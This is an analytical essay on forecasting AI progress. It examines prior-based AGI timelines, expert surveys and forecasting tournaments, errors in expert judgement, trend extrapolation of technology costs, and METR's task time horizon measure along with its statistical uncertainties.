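*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's framework from the research institute Epoch AI, explains that the framework treats the development of AGI as a sequence of trials. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the guide also appeared, called this approach useless, arguing that research has no clear first trial whose chance of success could be tied to that of every later one.

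The commenter is right that research differs from javelin throws, because researchers build on earlier work, while the order of the throws makes no difference. AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957, yet the rule gives 1957 the higher probability.

Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI needs several independent parts, each of which follows the rule. The chance of completing all of them starts very low and rises for some decades. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same as before, so success became less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. As a result, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred.

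This result assumes the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are still missing. If she knew that three independent parts were missing in 2020, after 64 years of work on each, her forecast would be much lower. Even Laplace's optimistic starting point would give each part a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and all three a 0.8% chance (0.2³). The combined chance would be higher if the parts weren't independent, for instance if one method improved all of them at once. Someone who thinks AGI is far away therefore makes a stronger case by naming several unrelated things that AI still lacks than by only counting the years.

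The starting date looks arbitrary too. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, and if the trials began in 5000 BC, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives only a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 8.9% for a start in 1956. But an ancient year contained very little technological progress. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, which gave a chance between 4% and 5%. He also considered a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, which gave 12%. The starting date matters much less if the first-trial probability is 1/1000, because the failures then lower the estimate only slightly.

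A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing Davidson's work, argued that AGI is probably closer than the rule implies. If the number of people interested in AI timing keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half the people who ever ask about it will live during the last doubling, so someone who asks today should expect AGI soon. The argument depends on that continued growth, because if interest levels off and AGI takes another two centuries, most people who ask will live long before it.

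The most serious objection is that the rule ignores visible progress. By June 1969, the United States had been trying to land people on the Moon for 97 months without success. If each month is a trial, Laplace's version gives a landing in July a chance of 1/99, or about 1%. But Apollo 10 had flown to within about 16 kilometres of the lunar surface in May, and Apollo 11 was almost ready to launch. Anyone who knew this had good reason to ignore the 97 months without a landing.

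Davidson accepts that the rule works poorly when people can measure their progress, and he meant his 8% as a starting point. In 2021, he thought the state of AI was a reason to lower the probability for the next few years, because no AI system could run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. AI systems now do parts of this work, so the current state of AI supports a smaller reduction, or perhaps an increase.

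## Errors in expert judgement about AI progress

A forecaster who wants to do more than count the years without success has to judge how close AI systems already are, and AI researchers are the obvious people to ask. Their best-known early forecasts, such as Simon's and Minsky's, gave dates that were decades too early. In recent years their forecast dates have tended to be too late, at least for AI systems' performance on tests.

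### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. These dates were often 50 years apart, in which case at least one of the two predictions must be wrong by 25 years or more.

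Armstrong and Sotala used the predicted dates to test two jokes about the field. The first, that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, turned out to be false. Among 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, had some support. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

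That conclusion depended on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert intuition or on another method, such as a model. As a result, they counted several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, as experts for one prediction and as non-experts for another. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and said that Grace had found the mistake because the data were public.

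Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the predictors did.

| Predictors | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. The difference doesn't show that any group is more accurate. People who already think general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may be a cause of their expertise rather than a result of it.

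People who publish predictions may be more optimistic than the rest of their field. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected human-level AI to take more than forty years. Historians who had only the published predictions from that time would think the field had been much more optimistic than it was.

The tendency to say "about twenty years" remained after the correction, but it is not necessarily a mistake. If AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, then until it arrives there is always a 50% chance that it will do so within the next twenty years, and a sensible forecaster would give the same answer every year. But she would need a reason to think the chance was constant, and few of the predictors gave one.

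Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for distrusting experts, which doesn't depend on the misread column. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but someone who predicts AI in 2045 gets no feedback for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same obstacle for forecasts of human extinction.

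Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which needs only money and hard work, and "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had yet. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof needs insight. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power until it matches the brain, and predicts AI for that year, assumes that only grind is left. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often did not justify this assumption.

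### Two wordings, two dates

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys large numbers of researchers rather than relying on people who publish predictions. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led the survey four times. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants who had published at six leading venues, according to AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things*.

The survey included two questions that sound nearly the same. One was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The other was when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts combined 774 responses and got a 50% chance of this by 2116.

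The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the question was about when occupations would be *automatable*, which is a matter of capability. More likely, the word "task" brings to mind small pieces of work, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" makes people think of a nurse or a judge and everything that could go wrong.

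AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, based on answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main dates.

| Survey | Machines better at every task (50% chance) | Every occupation automatable (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
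| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two answers is closing, but it is still more than half a century. Someone citing this survey could give either 2042 or 2098 as the experts' view.

Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question is framed can also move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For instance, a researcher can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance, or for its chance within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning the answers into one date also takes judgement. Each participant gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If three people's middle dates are 2030, 2045 and 2120, the median is 2045 but the mean is 2065.

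The date for tasks moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only 14 months apart. Without any news, it should have moved slightly further away, because participants who had given the past year some probability would have to move that probability to later years. So something must have surprised them, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that period. The date has moved closer in every survey since 2016, when it was 2061. If forecasters reacted fully to each piece of news, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they react too little. Three revisions are too few to show this, since three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time.

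It is also unclear how well the participants represent the field. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got answers from about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. These researchers are the most likely to know about unreleased systems, but they also have a financial interest in optimism.

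One of the survey's more specific forecasts already looks doubtful. In 2023, participants thought it would take 22 years for AI to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that the expert panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence counted mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming. The panel added that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be.

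### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of AI test results can be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts for 2042. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned a contest to predict such results. The forecasters expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts or superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments). They went through four stages of discussion. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

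By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do at mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
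| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected less progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off.

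The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. Experts had given it 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this question should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%. We would have learned much less about which group to trust if AI had failed to reach gold, because both groups expected it to fail. The same reasoning would then have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1 (97.7% divided by 91.4%).

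The experts still did badly. Their Brier score on this question would be 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.25 for someone who said 50%. But one result can't show that either group was badly calibrated.

The four results were not independent, because they all resulted from better language models. The evidence in favour of the experts is therefore much weaker than the odds of about 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios.

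The groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

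In both fields, the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy on the AI questions may therefore come as much from optimism about their own subject as from special knowledge of it. Across all the questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

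Individual participants in both groups did much better than educated members of the public but failed to beat either the "no change" baseline or the trend. This is less damning than it sounds, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is very hard to beat on such questions, though it would have been a terrible forecast for the AI tests.

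The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but none that it beat extrapolating the trend. Combining forecasts helps because people's separate errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error they all share. Suppose forecasters share an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each also has a separate error with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single forecaster's total error is then about 22 points (the square root of 10² + 20²). The average of 100 forecasters has an error of about 10 points, and adding more forecasters would hardly reduce it. On the AI questions, most of the error seems to have been shared.

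The Institute had hoped that accuracy on the 38 early questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

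### Forecasts made since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

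A reader objected in the comments that the set had only 15 problems. When the Institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, or 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the total by only two. The objection is a fair reason not to read much into the percentages, although one model that solves five problems is more useful than four that solve one each.

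Luck may also have played a part. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would have about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten equally good models tried independently, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 40%. The forecasters should have allowed for this, because the question was about the best score by any model. Their forecast of that score was too low, though it may have understated the real ability of AI by less than the scores suggest.

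In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what AI's task time horizon would be at the end of the year. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and in this survey it meant the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered most of the increase that the other two groups had expected by the end of the year.

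The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach 8 hours around September 2027. Even if it grew by the same number of hours each month, it would get there around September 2028. Yet when the Institute asked for the year it would reach 8 hours, the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. Many experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Asking how long the horizon will be by a given date may also draw different answers from asking when it will reach a given length, as the questions about tasks and occupations did.

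The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance of no agreement this century moves the median to about 2057. That is about 15 years later than the date for "every task" in AI Impacts' latest survey, even though the Institute asked more than a year later and its definition excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. AI Impacts surveyed different people, and experts may forecast a later date for a panel agreeing that AGI exists than for AGI itself.

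Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. A forecaster who is 60% confident that AI progress will be rapid might expect 90% of the panel to call it rapid if it is and 10% if it isn't. On average, she would then predict that 58% of the panel will call it rapid, which is close to her own probability. Another forecaster could give the same 58% because he expects the panel to be divided whatever happens. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had to correct how it described one such question.

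Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's superforecasters' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and its experts' forecasts rose 0.20 points. The superforecasters had started lower, and by 2026 the two groups' forecasts were almost the same.

A later survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, was mainly about the risks of AI, and most of its questions will take years to settle. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the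 models.

### Why forecasters expected too little

One possible cause is that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would be over 20,000. About two-thirds answered with a tenth of that or less. Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in 1978 that showing people more data points didn't help.

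This bias probably explains some public underestimates of AI. It is a weaker explanation for the experts' errors, since experts see exponential charts all the time. It also can't explain why the date they predicted for an 8-hour horizon was later than a straight-line extrapolation would give. Test scores don't grow exponentially for long, since they can't exceed 100%.

Anchoring may also cause errors in expert forecasts. People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, even when they know it is irrelevant. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. AI forecasters usually start from the current record, which is relevant, but they may still move too little from it.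 An organiser could test this by showing the current record to a random half of the participants.

Predicting little change works well on most questions, as the success of the "no change" baseline shows. Superforecasters earned their title largely on political questions with short lead times, where dramatic events were possible but rare. The caution that served them well there may well have led them to underestimate AI progress. Forecasters may also have kept relying on outdated facts about AI, an error the political scientist William Ascher called assumption drag.

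Forecasts also depend on which experts are surveyed. Researchers who work on general AI give early dates, while a survey that leaves out people at the leading companies may give late ones. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, judged that most early surveys of AI experts had strong sampling bias.

Incentives might explain some of the early dates. Armstrong and Sotala discuss the idea that researchers predict AI in about twenty years because this makes their work sound important, but won't be proven wrong until late in their careers. Their data fit this idea but don't test it, because people with nothing to gain might also say twenty years. These incentives don't explain the recent underestimates, since the Persuasion Tournament rewarded accuracy and superforecasters had no obvious reason to want AI to look weak.

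Of these influences, wording has the most direct evidence, because AI Impacts asked similar groups of researchers different questions and got very different dates. The other influences are plausible, but the tournament and the panel were not designed to separate their effects.

### Fast progress or weak tests

A high score on a test can mean that AI has become more capable, or that the test has stopped measuring what it should. Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often "saturate within two years of release", meaning that the best systems all score too high for the test to separate them. They also point to evidence of contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training text. Developers competing on a test may also train their models for it in ways that don't help with other work.

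Leaked answers can't easily explain all the surprises, since the Olympiad uses new problems every year and the LiveCodeBench Pro score also came from recent problems. But both use short, clearly stated contest problems, and excelling at these may be weak evidence of ability in the rest of a mathematician's or programmer's job.

The forecasters were predicting test scores, so weaknesses in the tests don't excuse their errors. Anyone forecasting a score should allow for leaked questions, training aimed at the test and record scores reached by luck. If these raised the scores, the forecasters misjudged how people would use the tests. That would be an error about AI development, but a different one from underestimating what the systems can do.

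Test scores can also jump when ability rises steadily. If a test's problems are mostly of similar difficulty, the best models will fail nearly all of them for a long time and then quickly come to solve most of them. Suppose each year's progress multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 7.3. The score would go from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% in successive years. Someone who saw it rise by 10 points in the first year might expect 22% in the next and would be surprised by 50%, although the rate of improvement had not changed.

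The benchmark surprises are thus good evidence that forecasters expected too little progress, but only weak evidence that progress was speeding up. To tell whether it was speeding up, a forecaster needs a measure that isn't capped at 100% and a record of how well that measure's trend predicted later values.

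## Extrapolating a trend and the size of its errors

The cost of a technology can fall at a steady percentage rate for decades. Forecasters can use old prices to check how well the trend up to one date predicted later prices. These checks are useful because participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament didn't beat simple trend extrapolation. They also show how large extrapolation's errors usually are, so a forecaster can give a range instead of a single figure.

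### Drift and shocks

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Many other technologies have also improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, though most much more slowly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) turns this pattern into a forecasting model that also predicts how large its own errors will be.

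The model uses the natural logarithm of the cost, because a constant percentage fall in the cost is a constant step down in its logarithm. Each year the logarithm moves by a fixed amount, called the drift (μ), plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how irregular the trend is.

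Shocks have lasting effects in this model. If a manufacturer finds a cheaper way to cut silicon, solar panels stay cheaper than they would have been, and the next year's change starts from the new price. Someone who draws a straight line through past prices assumes instead that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond therefore start their forecasts from the latest price and continue at the average rate of past change.

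If the forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error of her forecast, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the second bracket, the term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. That error is added again every year, so its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the lead time, and it is larger when the record is short. Once the lead time exceeds the length of the record, the drift term is larger than the shock term. The fraction in front allows for the forecaster having to estimate K too, and it is close to 1 unless she has very few data.

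The square root of the formula gives the typical size of the error, here in multiples of K:

| Lead time | With 5 past yearly changes | With 33 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 5.9 |

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by using it to predict past data from earlier data. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They went through each record year by year, estimated the drift from the last five changes and forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to check.

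The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain this by autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for it, θ, and found that 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every lead time. They chose that value after seeing the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Estimating θ directly from the cost records gave only about 0.25. The higher value may partly compensate for something else, such as changes in the trends.

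Using more past data made the forecasts better, at least up to 16 years, the longest window reported for the main test. Old data would have been misleading if rates of progress changed often, so the improvement suggests that most of these trends were fairly stable. At lead times beyond 11 years, progress seemed slightly slower than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this.

The test made extrapolation look more reliable than it would be in practice, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving and excluded those that were not. They left out American nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost had risen. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. The sample also consists mostly of chemicals (39 of the 53 technologies, by Farmer and Lafond's classification), and much of the chemical data comes from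 a single book published in 1972.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the most exciting trends were the hardest to forecast precisely.

### A forecast for solar panels

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 years of price changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023, ten years later, is therefore

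0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

in 2013 dollars. For the error, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/33, or about 13. Allowing for autocorrelation with θ at 0.63 raises this to about 23.5. The standard deviation of the error in the logarithm is then 0.15 × √23.5, or about 0.73, and e^0.73 is about 2.1. The price should therefore have about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.1 of the central forecast, between $0.15 and $0.62. The 95% range runs from $0.07 to $1.26.

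Even with 33 years of data and a strong trend, the 95% range is wide enough to include a price rise. Panels cost less in 2023 than the central forecast, though the price was well within that range. For 2030, the same method gives a central forecast of $0.15 and about a 5% chance that panels will cost more than they did in 2013.

### Time or production

Moore's law relates cost to time. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the two laws on nearly the same data and found that Wright's law gave slightly more accurate forecasts.

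The two laws are hard to tell apart because production has usually grown exponentially. If output doubles every three years and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, the cost will eventually fall by about 20% every three years, so a forecaster will get the same answer from either law. The laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. A steady trend over time can therefore depend on something else that happens to be growing steadily. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues applied the same approach to Wright's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), so that its forecasts also come with a range.

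### Models against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested models based on either Moore's law or Wright's law against expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists to estimate future costs and say how uncertain they are. They compared forecasts made in various earlier years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The models used only the data available when each forecast was made.

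The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were more likely to contain those costs. In forecasts for ten technologies in 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models. The 2019 results suggest that this reflects overconfidence rather than greater knowledge.

Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from an Italian climate research centre, similarly cautions that the study covers one period and related technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's longest hindcasts, by contrast, progress was slower than expected, so it would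 be a mistake to correct every extrapolation in the same direction.

Experts may be more useful if researchers ask them about something other than cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customisation each installation needed. They used the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast the cost would fall. When they checked the method on three established technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with the actual costs.

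*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford and sets out what remains to be done. Methods for forecasting costs are better developed than methods for forecasting how technologies spread. The studies Lafond cites as still in progress include one on how predictable the spread of technologies is and another on whether that spread is accelerating.

Extrapolation has predicted the price of solar panels reasonably well but their use badly, which is why adoption needs separate study. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended the past growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error range and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2025 solar supplied well under a tenth of the world's energy.

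Researchers also disagree about which model to extrapolate. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that forecasts with the same assumed rate of learning still differed a great deal depending on whether experience with one type of machine, or in one country, was assumed to help the others.

### METR's task time horizon

The best-known AI trend of this kind is METR's task time horizon. METR tests AI systems on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks take skilled people longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the system's predicted chance of success is 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs and serves as a measure of difficulty. An AI system usually finishes such a task much faster.

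*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 320.

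To extrapolate from Opus 4.5, multiply 320 minutes by 2 for each doubling time that passes. METR fitted the doubling time from three starting dates, and they give very different forecasts:

| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | Forecast one year after Opus 4.5 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |

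After two years, the slowest trend reaches tasks that take a person less than two working weeks, while the fastest reaches tasks that take about nine months.

The choice of the trend's starting date matters more than the uncertainty about Opus 4.5. METR's 95% interval for that model runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Extrapolating one year from the ends of that interval gives 10 to 44 hours on the 2019 trend and 49 to 211 hours on the 2024 trend, so the two ranges don't overlap. A wrong starting value multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, but the error from a wrong growth rate grows every year, as the error from a wrong drift does in Farmer and Lafond's formula.

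A forecaster who starts in 2019 has more data, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts suggest that longer records usually help. But if the pace changed around 2024, the older data will lower her forecast. If she starts in 2024, she avoids that problem but relies on less than two years of models, so a few lucky or unlucky results could distort the trend. She can't use the error formula to decide, because it assumes that the growth rate never changed. The formula also hasn't been tested on progress this fast. METR's slowest trend amounts to a drift of about 1.3 a year, while the fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, had a drift of 0.84.

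### How much the measurement matters

The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older set of tasks instead of 89 with the new one, which would lower the one-year forecast from 93 hours to 54. METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of some older models and raised those of recent ones.

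Progress also seems to be easier on some parts of the scale than on others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differed in difficulty for AI systems. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain part of the fast growth since 2024, because GPT-4o, released in May of that year, had a time horizon of only about 6 minutes.

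A rough check is to use only models above that stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon therefore doubled about every 113 days, which is slower than the 2024 trend but much faster than the trend since 2019. Two models are too few to establish a growth rate, but the easy stretch probably doesn't explain all of the apparent speed-up.

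The times METR uses for how long tasks take humans may also be a source of error. METR usually averages the times of people who completed a task, and for some tasks it has only an estimate. In a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters. Allowing for people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

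ErnestScribbler could not test one exception. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. Small errors in the doubling time also cause larger errors in the forecast. If the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter than 88.6 days, the one-year forecast changes from 93 hours to 72 or 127.

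In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) reported that the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be 256 minutes, and the one-year forecasts would fall to about 15 and 74 hours, before accounting for any change in the doubling times.

### Why the forecasts are hard to score

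METR has warned since May 2026 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Both forecasts, 19 and 93 hours, are above that limit. A result below 16 hours would be evidence against both, especially the faster one, but a result above 16 hours would not rule out either.

METR has too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs many tasks that the model fails. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of those.

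A simplified example shows how unstable this makes the estimate. Suppose the only informative tasks are ten that take 16 hours each, and a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. If the model solves seven of the ten, its odds are 7 to 3 and its horizon is about 37 hours. If it solves eight, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it solves nine, it is 144 hours. Results on one or two tasks could therefore change which trend looks right.

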